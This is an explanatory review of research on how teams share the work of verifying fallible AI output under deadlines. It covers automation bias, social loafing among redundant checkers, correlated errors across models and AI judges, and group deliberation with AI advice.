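# How groups share the work of checking AI output under time pressure

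## What a group has to decide when it checks AI output

AI systems write summaries, code, proofs and analyses faster than people can confirm them, and some of what they write is wrong. When several people use such a system together, they share the job of catching its mistakes, usually before a deadline. How they divide that job affects how many mistakes get through. Much of the relevant research is older than today's AI and comes from aviation, industrial inspection and medicine, where people have checked machines and each other for decades.

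Four analysts might have an hour before a briefing to check forty findings that an AI system has drawn from several hundred documents. Each finding is a sentence or two long, with a pointer to its source. Reading them all takes about ten minutes, but checking whether they are true takes much longer because someone has to open the sources. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific research, describes the same imbalance. A system may produce a literature review or a data analysis within moments, but a researcher may have to read the original sources or reproduce the result to know whether it is reliable, and spends that time even if the work turns out to be sound.

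The four have to decide who checks what. They could take ten findings each, or sort them by subject so that the accountant checks the accounts. The drawback of dividing the work is that nobody sees the whole. *TeamBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents coordinate, included a small human study in which teams of three people worked in separate roles. In 32 surveys about what went wrong, the most common answers were time pressure (17) and information missing across roles (14).

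The group also has to decide whether anyone should recheck a finding that a colleague has already checked. A second check increases confidence in that finding but leaves less time for other findings. If two people then disagree about whether finding 12 misreads its source, the group needs a way to settle the disagreement. The group also has to choose what to leave unchecked. If they never discuss this, the unchecked findings will be whichever ones remain on the list when the hour runs out.

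### Terms

*Verification* means checking an AI output against evidence other than the output itself, closely enough to catch a wrong claim. For example, an analyst verifies a finding by reading the relevant page of its source, but not by rereading the finding and thinking it sounds right.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two errors people make when using automated aids. Her participants flew simulated flights and watched gauges with the help of an automated monitor that was usually right. An *omission error* is missing a problem because the machine did not point it out, as when a gauge moves into its red zone, the monitor gives no message, and the participant does nothing. A *commission error* is following a machine's wrong advice although other available evidence contradicts it, as when the monitor tells the participant to press a button and the participant presses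 it even though the gauge reads normal. The difference matters for the four analysts because checking the AI's list of forty findings can expose wrong findings, but it cannot reveal an important document that the AI overlooked.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to use a machine's output in place of one's own search for information. The definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, covers errors of both omission and commission. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students, each working alone, prescribed drugs in a simulated system. Wrong decision support raised their omission errors by 24.5% to 33.3%, depending on the task, compared with having no alerts. Their rate of commission errors, meaning acceptance of false alerts, was between 51.7% and 65.8%.

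*Over-reliance* is accepting AI advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting AI advice that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that people who accept everything from an accurate system will score well without having judged anything. If 36 of the forty findings are correct, analysts who accept all of them are right 90% of the time. Rejecting more advice does not by itself solve this problem. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) received advice that was right on three trials in four, and they overrode it on 30.5% of trials. About two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

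*Redundancy* means having more than one person check the same item. In *parallel checking*, they check it at the same time, like two pilots watching one autopilot. In *sequential checking*, one goes after the other, like two radiologists reading the same mammogram. A *blind check* is made without seeing what an earlier checker or the AI concluded. *Social loafing* is putting less effort into a task when working in a team than when working alone. People pull less hard on a rope when others are pulling too, and some experiments have found that second checkers also put in less effort.

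*Triage* means using a signal to decide which items get more checking, as when an AI risk score determines how many radiologists read a scan. *Arbitration* turns conflicting judgments into one decision, whether by discussion, a vote, a third reader or an editor. *Scalable oversight* is AI safety researchers' term for methods that let people judge AI work they could not judge well unaided, for instance by having a second AI system criticise the first one's answer before a person rules on it. These methods often still need human checkers, who are also short of time.

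### What a second checker adds

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) sets out the usual arithmetic argument for redundancy before testing it. Suppose one checker catches 70% of errors. A second checker who is equally good and completely independent misses 30% of the errors the first one missed, so together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and catch 91%, a gain of 21 percentage points. A third such checker raises the catch rate to 97.3%, a gain of only about six points. In general, *n* independent checkers who each catch a share *d* of the errors together catch 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ of them.

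A 70% catch rate is probably optimistic. In Cymek's study, people working alone under mild time pressure found about 40% of the letters hidden in simulated mammograms. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people corrected wrong AI advice on 43.8% of the relevant trials with one interface and 35.4% with another. If each checker catches 40% of errors, two independent checkers together catch 64% and three catch 78.4%.

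The calculation also assumes that an error is caught if either checker objects. If the team instead drops a finding only when both object, the same two people, each catching 70% of the errors, remove just 49%, which is worse than one of them working alone. Three people with a majority vote remove 78.4%. But the either-objects rule also challenges more correct findings. If each checker wrongly objects to one correct finding in ten, a pair will challenge 19% of the correct findings under that rule, compared with 1% when both must object. A group therefore can't tell how much a second checker helps until it has decided how to settle disagreements.

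Two checkers are independent if the second is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the first missed it. This can fail even between people who never speak, since people who learned the same methods from the same teachers tend to find the same errors hard to spot. Suppose half the wrong findings are blatant, so everybody catches them, and half are subtle, so anyone with this team's training catches only 40%. Each checker still catches 70% on average. But a second checker adds nothing on the blatant half and raises the catch rate on the subtle half only to 64%, so the pair catches 82% overall, rather than the 91% that independent checkers would catch.

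Shared tools have a similar effect, and using tools from different companies helps less than a group might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions to three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all now several generations old. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro puts the usual figure among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

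A formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges would provide as much evidence as a panel whose errors are correlated. For *n* judges whose errors have average correlation *ρ*, the number is about *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 for a panel of nine AI judges, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51, even when all ten agreed. People do not seem to give less weight to agreement when errors are correlated. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) followed quiz teams with two AI advisers. The AI misled teams that had started with the right answer only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both advisers gave the same wrong answer.

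Letting the second checker see the first one's answer is the most direct way to lose independence. Hospitals often require two nurses to check a drug dose. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review, cites observations in which nurses did more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most checks, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

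Engineers who estimate human error in nuclear plants use an equation for partial dependence that gives a rough sense of the size of the loss. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives its general form. If a person would fail at a task with probability *k* when independent, the probability after an earlier failure is *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*, where *a* runs from 0 (no dependence) to 1 (the second failure is certain). For two checkers who each miss 30%, the equation gives the following results.

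| Dependence | *a* | Second checker misses what the first missed | Pair catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 30% | 91% |
| Low | 5% | 33.5% | 90% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 40% | 88% |
| High | 50% | 65% | 80.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The equation describes successive actions by plant operators, so applying it to checkers is an analogy. Yang and Park also point out that the five levels never had a documented basis. Their own estimates, from student operators on a simulator, ranged from about 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions, and each was based on only one or two double failures. Still, the table suggests that mild dependence reduces the benefit only slightly, while strong dependence can eliminate it.

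Strong dependence between checkers is avoidable. Cymek's blind pairs knew that somebody else was also checking, yet they found 70.9% of the targets, more than the 64.9% that two independent solo inspectors would have found. The groups had only about twenty people each, and the "partners'" computers were not really connected, so nothing could pass between them.

### Spreading checks or doubling them

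Checking an item a second time takes time that could have gone to an item nobody has checked. In an example with invented numbers, four analysts have 240 minutes between them to check forty findings. Each check takes six minutes, so they can do 40 checks, enough to check every finding once or half of them twice. Four of the findings are wrong, and each analyst catches 70% of the errors in the findings they check.

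Checking every finding once catches 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 errors on average. If the analysts instead check twenty random findings twice each, they can expect those findings to include two of the four errors, and they catch 2 × 0.91 = 1.82 on average. Checking everything once therefore catches about one more error, even when the checkers are perfectly independent.

Checking some findings twice can catch more errors than checking every finding once if the team can tell which findings are suspect. Suppose a signal flags half the findings, and that half contains a share *s* of the errors. If one check on everything catches a fraction *d* of all errors, two independent checks on the flagged half catch *s* × (1 − (1 − *d*)²). The second is larger only if *s* is more than 1/(2 − *d*), which is about 77% when *d* is 0.7. If three of four errors were in the flagged half, checking that half twice would catch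 an average of 3 × 0.91 = 2.73 errors, slightly fewer than the 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 caught by checking everything once.

The threshold is lower for weaker checkers. At a catch rate of 40% it falls to 62.5%, because a weak checker misses so much that a second look at the same finding is nearly as productive as a first look at a new one. Dependence between checkers raises the threshold. At the "high" level in the table, the flagged half would need to hold 87% of the errors for checkers who catch 70%.

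*VStress* (2026) made this kind of comparison with AI verifiers instead of people. One policy used 5,120 checks to check 5,120 items once each, and the other used the same number to check 1,024 items five times each. Checking five times did slightly better, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on right items and on wrong ones) of 0.638 against 0.605. But those verdicts were used to train another model, where an unchecked item does little harm. The analysts have to hand in all forty findings, and any they leave unchecked could be wrong. If they check a random half, there is only about a 5% chance that it includes all four errors.

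A team that always spot-checks ten findings gets weaker assurance as the list of findings grows. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates how many claims in an AI-written document a perfect checker must sample before a clean result means much. If half of all documents are sound and the other half contain two false claims each, the checker has to examine 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, to be at least 80% sure that a document with no detected errors is sound.

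### Where the evidence comes from

Laboratory experiments compare one checker with two under the same conditions, though often with students and simple tasks. Field observations record people doing real work, but few conditions are held constant. There is a randomised trial in breast screening. There are incident reports on the checking of military targets, but they cover only cases where something failed, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

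Few studies combine a group, a fallible AI and a time limit under the researchers' control. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 experimental papers on "human-AI teams" published up to April 2025. Of the 58 set-ups in those papers, 34 had one human and one AI, and seven had two humans and one AI. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers in full and found that only 20 specified who could see the AI's output. Without that detail, readers can't tell whether a check was blind. The count is discouraging, but they chose the papers to show variety, so it doesn't measure the whole field.

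Most of the evidence on deadlines comes from events that already had one. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) looks at hackathons, and *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) looks at teams on a short research project. In both, checking was among the first things teams cut back on. The sprint paper also offers a prediction for others to test, through a controlled comparison of teams with shared or private AI assistants under tight or looser deadlines.

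## Two people checking one machine in cockpit and inspection experiments

Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested whether a second person helps catch a machine's mistakes. They began with simulated flights and later used a simulated chemical plant and visual inspection tasks. The experiments compared pairs with people working alone. Most included a fallible machine, which was a scripted program rather than a modern AI system. Several put people under time pressure, but none compared a tight limit with a loose one.

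### Pilots and co-pilots

Skitka's report to NASA starts with people working alone. Eighty students flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated monitor that announced events and recommended a response. The monitor failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the monitor missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The monitor still improved results overall, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89.

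These students underestimated the machine's accuracy, guessing that about 82% of its directives were right when the true figure was 94%. Yet they followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Students who agreed that the monitor had let them offload responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors.

Skitka then added a second person in an experiment with 144 students, who worked as 48 pairs and 48 individuals. In each pair, the pilot kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pressed all the buttons needed to respond to events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. The co-pilot helped watch for these events while working through 75 two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's navigation and radio work. Both knew that they shared responsibility for monitoring, that the automated monitor could be wrong, and that the gauges and map were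 always right. Over four flights, the automated monitor missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

Participants made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of a possible six of each. Almost 80% followed at least two wrong directives, although they could have detected the mistakes by checking the gauges or the map. Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either kind of error.

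An experiment of this size could have failed to detect a modest benefit from a second person. If one person misses 1.85 of six events on average, two people checking independently would both miss about 0.57. With 48 crews of each size and the variation that Skitka reports, the experiment would very probably have detected a difference that large, but more often than not it would have failed to detect a benefit half that size. So the second person probably added less than an independent checker would, but may have added something.

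The co-pilots were also in a poor position to help. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds before returning to normal, and only the pilot could respond. In that time, a co-pilot in the middle of a multiplication had to look up, notice the gauge and alert the pilot. The result therefore applies better to a colleague who is partly watching the screen while doing other work than to a second checker with nothing else to do.

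Skitka also tried to make people check more. Skitka told one group that they could verify the monitor's directives, told a second that they must, and taught a third about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. The first group made 3.84 commission errors on average and the second made 3.31, which was not a significant improvement. The third made 2.59. Half of all participants saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every directive, but it made no difference.

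Nothing that Skitka tried reduced omission errors, probably because a missed event gives no sign that a check is due.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the crew study in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*. Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center ran a parallel study with professional pilots, and the two-person crews made these errors too. That study had no matching group of pilots flying alone, so it does not show whether they would have done worse without a partner.

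### Accountability

If people check less because they feel less responsible, holding them accountable for the result might make them check more. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried this in 1998 with pilots trained on aircraft with computerised cockpits, and found no significant effect on the pilots' performance.

However, when Mosier and colleagues went back over the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely than the others to double-check it and less likely to make errors. This does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that never appeared. A group that asks its members afterwards what they checked may therefore get sincere but wrong answers.

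Other attempts to impose responsibility have had mixed results. *Check the box!*, a 2023 paper on AI in hiring, cites flight simulations in which making people responsible for overall performance or for accurate decisions reduced automation bias. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on an AI hiring tool in which stressing to users that the final decision was theirs did not help. Such a reminder does not tell people that anyone will review how well they personally checked. Researchers in Berlin later tested what happens when people expect such a review.

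### Counting checks in a simulated chemical plant

Skitka counted errors, so her results cannot show whether people in pairs checked less than people working alone. The Berlin researchers measured checking directly, in a simulated control room where participants did three jobs at once. They did mental arithmetic to order chemicals, opened and closed valves to change coolant, and supervised an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis such as "temperature high", they had to click on two readings. They had five seconds to start, and each click added three more.

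In the earliest of these studies, from 2007, Domeinski and colleagues found that people who believed they had a partner checked the automation less. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013) reported the same result with 46 people, and those who thought a crewmate was monitoring the same process were also more likely to miss its unexpected failures. Neither study compared a pair's combined checks with an individual's, so two people who each check less may still check more in total than one person does.

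In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey compared people working alone with people who believed they had a partner. Each of the 36 participants saw 144 diagnoses. Those working alone fully checked 112 on average, and those who believed they had a partner checked 85. When the researchers counted a diagnosis as checked if either partner had checked it, pairs covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

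The researchers took this to mean that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second checker, but the experiment is too small to establish that by itself. Its statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the pairs' advantage of about six fewer checks to 31 more, and at the upper end pairs would have checked nearly everything. Solo participants left only 32 diagnoses unchecked, so there was little room for improvement. If both partners had kept checking at the solo rate, independently of each other, they would have covered about 137 of the 144 diagnoses. By that estimate, reduced effort led to 12 fewer checks. The automation never failed during the session, so the missing checks could not have let an error through.

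Over the 48 minutes, people working alone gradually checked slightly more, while people with a partner checked slightly less. Pairs had a clear advantage for about the first eight minutes, but it almost vanished after that. A short experiment may therefore overstate the benefit of a second checker.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) also counted the failures people caught. Participants with a partner found 25% fewer than people working alone, and a pair's combined result was no better than one person's. Another group worked with partners but expected individual feedback afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone, and their pairs did better than individuals. Manzey and colleagues had also found that expecting feedback reduced the loss of effort. That expectation seems to have helped here, whereas Skitka's instruction to verify did not.

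### Inspecting the same image twice

In the chemical plant, both partners watched the machine at the same time. Cymek's 2024 experiments tested sequential checks, with no machine to supervise. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, using the mouse to sharpen a small area at a time. This let Cymek record how much of each image they uncovered and how long they took. Only one image in ten contained a target. The frame around each set of four images turned yellow after 24 seconds and pink after 36 to signal participants to hurry, but they could keep searching.

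In the blind experiment, 20 people worked alone, 19 believed they were the first of two inspectors and 21 believed they were the second. Having a partner did not reduce the time people spent or the area they searched, so the experiment showed no sign of loafing. Pairs found 71% of the targets, against 40% for people alone. They also raised more false alarms, but only 3.0 across all 320 images, compared with 1.6 for people alone.

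Pairs did slightly better than two independent solo inspectors, and this seems to be because each person found a little more when they had a partner, not because partners were especially good at finding targets the other missed. Of the nine targets in each block of 80 images, first inspectors found 4.47, second inspectors 4.10, and people working alone 3.58. Two people working independently at the first and second inspectors' rates would together find about 73% of the targets, close to the pairs' 71%. The differences between individuals were not statistically significant, so chance may explain why people with a partner found more.

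In the non-blind experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that they believed their partner had made but that Cymek had scripted. The marks covered every target in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter, as if a reliable colleague had become tired.

| | Seconds per image | False alarms in 320 images | Targets found in the last quarter (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
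| Working alone | 7.62 | 1.58 | 3.21 |
| First inspector | 8.89 | 3.84 | 4.00 |
| Second inspector | 7.02 | 0.42 | 3.05 |
| Pair combined | 16.04 | 4.28 | 6.06 |

Second inspectors searched for significantly less time than first inspectors. They also raised fewer false alarms than either first inspectors or people working alone. But they did not search for significantly less time than people working alone, so they were not loafing by the usual definition. Much of the gap in search time between first and second inspectors arose because first inspectors took longer than people working alone, though that difference just missed statistical significance. First inspectors perhaps took longer because they knew that a colleague would see their marks.

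Pairs again found more targets than individuals, 67% against 36% in the last quarter. Cymek calculated the pair figure by combining the targets that first inspectors found with those that second inspectors found. The second inspectors had seen only the script, and in the last quarter they saw no marks at all, so the figure does not show how a pair performs when one person sees the other's work. The second inspectors also never saw a wrong mark, so the experiment did not test whether they would have corrected one.

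In both experiments, pairs also spent about twice as much time on each image as individuals did. Neither experiment tested individuals with twice as long to search, so the results can't separate the benefit of a second person from that of more searching. A group with a fixed number of hours would want to know how much each contributes.

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot arm had apparently inspected and marked. The robot's marks were complete for three blocks of images, but in the last block they left out five of the 24 defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. The evidence for a real difference is modest, because the reported test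 statistic passes the usual 5% threshold only on a one-sided test.

Both groups spent about the same time searching and uncovered about the same area of the boards. The researchers suggest that people working after the robot searched as much but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a log of minutes spent or documents opened would not show the problem.

The robot and the student still did better together than either alone. The robot marked 19 of the 24 defects in the last block. Students working alone found about 80% of defects over the whole experiment, which is also about 19 in 24. If the students left the robot's correct marks in place, the pair caught about 22 of the 24.

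### Loafing, workload or sensible trust

The feedback experiments are the best evidence that people with partners loaf. Participants who expected feedback checked more than the other pairs did on the same tasks, so the others could have checked more too. The extra checking may have taken effort away from their other jobs, but Cymek describes a 2022 chemical-plant experiment in which second inspectors checked a reliable partner's work less without putting any more effort into the job that was theirs alone. Loafing also affects simpler tasks. Skitka cites a study in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

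Loafing may be partly deliberate. In Cymek's non-blind experiment, second inspectors were less inclined than first inspectors to say that they had worked as hard as they would have alone, though the difference narrowly missed significance. But in the robot experiment, both groups reported equally high effort, so people who loaf may not always know it.

A heavy workload may make loafing worse. In the 2022 experiment, where people had three jobs, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's results checked much less than people working alone. In the 2024 experiment, where they had only one job, the reduction was small and not significant. Cymek warns that the two experiments differed in other ways. An alert in the chemical plant covered a whole product, so confirming it meant going through all the readings, while a mark on an image could be confirmed with one look. Workload could also explain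 much of the result in Skitka's flights, because every co-pilot had to do the multiplication problems and she never tested crews without them.

Some of the reduction may be reasonable. If a first checker catches 95% of errors, only 5% are left for a second, who may do more good elsewhere. People seem to respond to how good their partner is. In a document-checking experiment that Cymek describes, second reviewers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reviewer, but not after a less reliable one. In another study, on ultrasonic inspection of metal parts, participants who were told that their partner was highly experienced found as many flaws as those who weren't, probably because both groups could see that the partner was catching only 66% of them.

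Trust of this kind does not explain the 2016 chemical-plant results. Partners could not see each other's checks, so they had no evidence of how well the other was doing. They might have come to trust the automation, which never failed, but it was equally reliable for people working alone, who checked slightly more over time.

Even well-founded trust is a problem when the partner's performance changes. After three blocks in which the robot marked every defect, the students working with it could not tell a board without defects from one on which the robot had missed a defect. An analyst who rechecks a colleague's list has a similar problem if the colleague put the same tick beside the findings she checked carefully and the ones she skimmed.

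The remedy depends on the explanation. Recording who checked what, and how well, should help against loafing. If people are instead relying on a partner they believe to be good, they need to find out when that partner starts missing things. One way is to plant known errors and see who catches them. Airport security already projects images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to keep screeners alert, and Cymek suggests planting targets to improve detection in other visual searches.

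### Students and professionals

Experiments with students can isolate the effect of believing that one has a partner, because researchers can keep the task and the machine the same. They are a much weaker guide to how often errors get through in real work. In Skitka's first experiment the monitor failed on 12 events out of 100, far more often than cockpit automation does, which gave participants plenty of reason to be suspicious. But they had only brief training, and nobody's safety depended on them. The high failure rate would tend to make participants catch more errors than professionals do, and the brief training and low stakes would tend to make them catch fewer. The experiments can't show which effect is larger.

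Partners in the Berlin experiments also could not talk to each other. The findings therefore apply to people who check separately and pool their results, as two radiologists might, but not to a team that argues about a doubtful case.

Students in a laboratory know that someone is watching them, which probably makes them loaf less. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks?*, the researchers who ran the robot experiment say motivation tends to fall much further in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. Cymek adds that measuring the size of the problem would require testing skilled workers in their normal workplaces.

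Professional experience gives some protection against a machine's wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. A second expert who sees the same wrong suggestion is therefore likely to make some of the same mistakes, even if neither expert is loafing.

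## Groups that discuss AI advice before deciding

People who discuss AI output can explain what they noticed instead of only pooling their results, so a member who spots an error can show it to the others. But the group usually has to settle on one answer, and how it does so affects which errors remain in it. Since 2023, several experiments have given advice from a fallible AI to groups, or to individuals with several advisers. Only one had a stated limit on discussion time, which was the same for every team.

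### Predicting reoffending alone or in a group

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants read short profiles giving each defendant's age, race, criminal record and current charge. They also saw a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that courts in several US states have used. After some practice cases with feedback, they judged six more.

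Of these participants, 93 worked alone and 233 worked in 92 groups, which discussed each case in a text chat and had to agree on an answer. Each group started with three members, but 43 shrank to two. The researchers compared accuracy, reliance, confidence, understanding of the AI, fairness and accountability.

| Outcome | Alone | In a group | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.3% | 57.8% | No |
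| Followed the AI, all cases | 60% | 73% | Yes |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 53% | 68% | Yes |
| Rejected the AI when it was right | 37% | 24% | Yes |
| Confidence when rightly overruling the AI (1 to 5) | 3.81 | 4.09 | Yes, narrowly |
| Understanding of what drove the AI's predictions (correlation) | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| Accuracy gap between White and Black defendants | 14 points | 1.8 points | Yes |
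| Credit given to the AI for right decisions (1 = an equal share) | 0.89 | 0.96 | Yes |

Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out because COMPAS was right on only 56.7% of the profiles. At the rates in the table, a group is 13 points more accurate than an individual when the AI is right and 15 points less accurate when it is wrong, so the group is more accurate overall only if the AI is right more than about 54% of the time. With a much more accurate AI, groups that behaved this way would score well above individuals but would still catch fewer of the AI's errors (32% against 47%).

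The fairness result is encouraging but uncertain, since groups and individuals differed significantly on only one of seven fairness measures. Group members gave the AI more credit for right decisions and themselves less, but they did not give it more of the blame for wrong ones.

Participants in this experiment could not verify a prediction, because every member of a group had the same profile and no other source to check. In a pilot study, people without the AI were right only 47.5% of the time. The groups were pooling opinions about a hard case, whereas four analysts who disagree about a finding can read the document behind it.

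### The AI as tiebreaker

The chat logs suggest one reason groups relied on the AI more. When members could not agree, some proposed using its prediction to decide. "Let's just go with the machine," one wrote. Using the prediction to settle a disagreement counts it twice, because the members had all seen it before forming their own views.

A rough calculation suggests that tie-breaking could make a large difference in pairs. If three people each independently follow a wrong prediction 53% of the time, a majority of them will follow it 54.5% of the time, only slightly more often than one person would. But a pair that disagrees has no majority. If every divided pair defers to the AI, a pair rejects a wrong prediction only when both members do, so it follows 1 − 0.47² = 78% of wrong predictions. With the experiment's mix of pairs and trios, groups would follow about 65% of wrong predictions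 and 77% of right ones. The observed figures were 68% and 76%.

The match does not prove that ties were the cause. People's opinions are not independent, since some defendants look risky to everyone. Comparing the pairs with the trios would be a better test.

Discussion sometimes helped groups reject the AI's advice. In one group, a member objected that the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others agreed to overrule the AI. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the AI's answer when members hold weak, conflicting opinions, and reject it when someone confidently disagrees.

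In 13 groups, members had started with opposing views about how race or the type of charge affects the risk of reoffending. These groups disagreed with the AI more often, following it on 60% of cases compared with 75% in the other 79 groups, but they were not reliably more accurate.

### Adding an objector or a second opinion

If groups defer because nobody objects strongly, they could appoint a devil's advocate to test the prevailing view by arguing against it. People often play this role without conviction, and some worry that it will make them unpopular. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, gave the role to a chatbot running on GPT-3.5.

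In one experiment, 350 people in 120 groups predicted reoffending with the help of a new AI model. Each person made a prediction before seeing the AI's, and each group decided by majority after discussion. A chatbot argued against either the AI's recommendation or the majority's first opinion. It either raised its objections once at the start or kept responding during the discussion.

Of the four chatbot versions tested, only the one that kept arguing against the AI significantly improved accuracy compared with groups that had no chatbot, by 0.135 on a standardised scale (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because one of four comparisons could easily reach that level by chance. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong advice.

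The chatbot also did not reliably help where the AI was weakest. The researchers had trained the AI without examples of Black defendants with few previous offences, and it was right on only 37.5% of such cases in the experiment. The chatbot had no information about this gap and objected to the AI's recommendations whether they were right or wrong, so its objections did not help the group tell which recommendations to doubt.

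Arguing also had drawbacks. Groups with the most successful version of the chatbot had the highest accuracy, but they wrote about 198 more words than groups without a chatbot. Their members also rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful. Some groups tired of the chatbot when it repeated itself, and one participant suggested letting "the devil dance by its own".

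*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) tested the effect of a second opinion on people working alone, so its results don't cover group discussion. In the first experiment, 428 people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Some also saw another person's judgment.

The second opinion made people less likely to follow wrong AI advice but more likely to reject correct advice, and their accuracy did not change significantly. Part of the problem was that the peers who disagreed with the AI the most were often wrong themselves. They agreed with it on about six of the 20 reviews, and a peer with that record could have been right on at most 11.

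Participants also seem to have read very little. Each review was nearly 300 words long, but the median participant finished the whole task in 176 seconds, or about nine seconds per review. They had no deadline, though their fee was mostly fixed however long they took. A second opinion probably changed whom many of them copied more than how carefully they read.

A second experiment gave similar results whether the opinion supposedly came from a person or from another AI. In a third, people could ask for a second opinion. In some cases, those who asked at least once followed wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often, but only when the second adviser agreed with the AI fairly often.

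These results are early. A current model would probably make better objections than GPT-3.5, but it could also defend a wrong answer more persuasively. Later work has tended to study other outcomes. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tested a devil's advocate in groups where some members had more power than others, and examined how it affected people's sense of safety, willingness to speak and satisfaction. These outcomes may matter for whether a junior analyst speaks up, but they do not measure how many AI errors the group catches.

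### Quiz teams with two AI advisers

The participants in the *AI, Take the Wheel* quiz tournaments knew much more about their task. Nine teams, made up of 23 experienced quiz players, played 24 matches in June 2025. Before each round or match, teams picked two AI teammates from a pool. The tournaments used 16 AI agents in all, running on models from 2024 and 2025 such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

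In one part of the game, the players discussed a question and gave an answer without help. They then saw two AI answers, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and could keep their own answer, take one of the AIs' or give a new one. For example, one question was which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The players answered nitrogen. One AI's answer was carbon, with 93% confidence, and the other's was nitrogen, with 87%. The players kept nitrogen, which was right.

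Across 1,440 such decisions, the players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. An AI chosen at random from the two was right 59.4% of the time. Even someone who always knew which AI to pick would have been right only 77.6% of the time.

Teams that started with a wrong answer failed to take an available right one 3.9% of the time, while teams that started with a right answer switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time. Both rates are approximate because their case counts (998 and 666) add up to more than 1,440.

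The 1.7% is not comparable with the 68% for the reoffending groups, because it leaves out teams that had no right answer to begin with. On about half the questions, players had no answer or weren't confident in one, and they then took an AI answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. That means teams accepted roughly 190 wrong answers this way, compared with about 11 that replaced right ones. A quiz team with no answer loses nothing by taking the AI's, but analysts who do the same put an unchecked claim into their briefing.

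Teams were most likely to keep a wrong answer when one AI gave the same wrong answer and the other gave the right one. They failed to switch in 64.5% of these cases. There were only 31 such cases, but they accounted for about half of all missed opportunities. Teams that had been confident in their first answer kept it in 17 of 21 cases.

When one AI agreed with the team and the other did not, the team was still usually better off keeping its answer. That answer was right in roughly 180 cases or more, while in 31 cases it was wrong and the other AI was right. Always switching would therefore have done far more harm than good. To find the exceptions, players needed to consider why the other AI disagreed, which they could not learn by counting votes.

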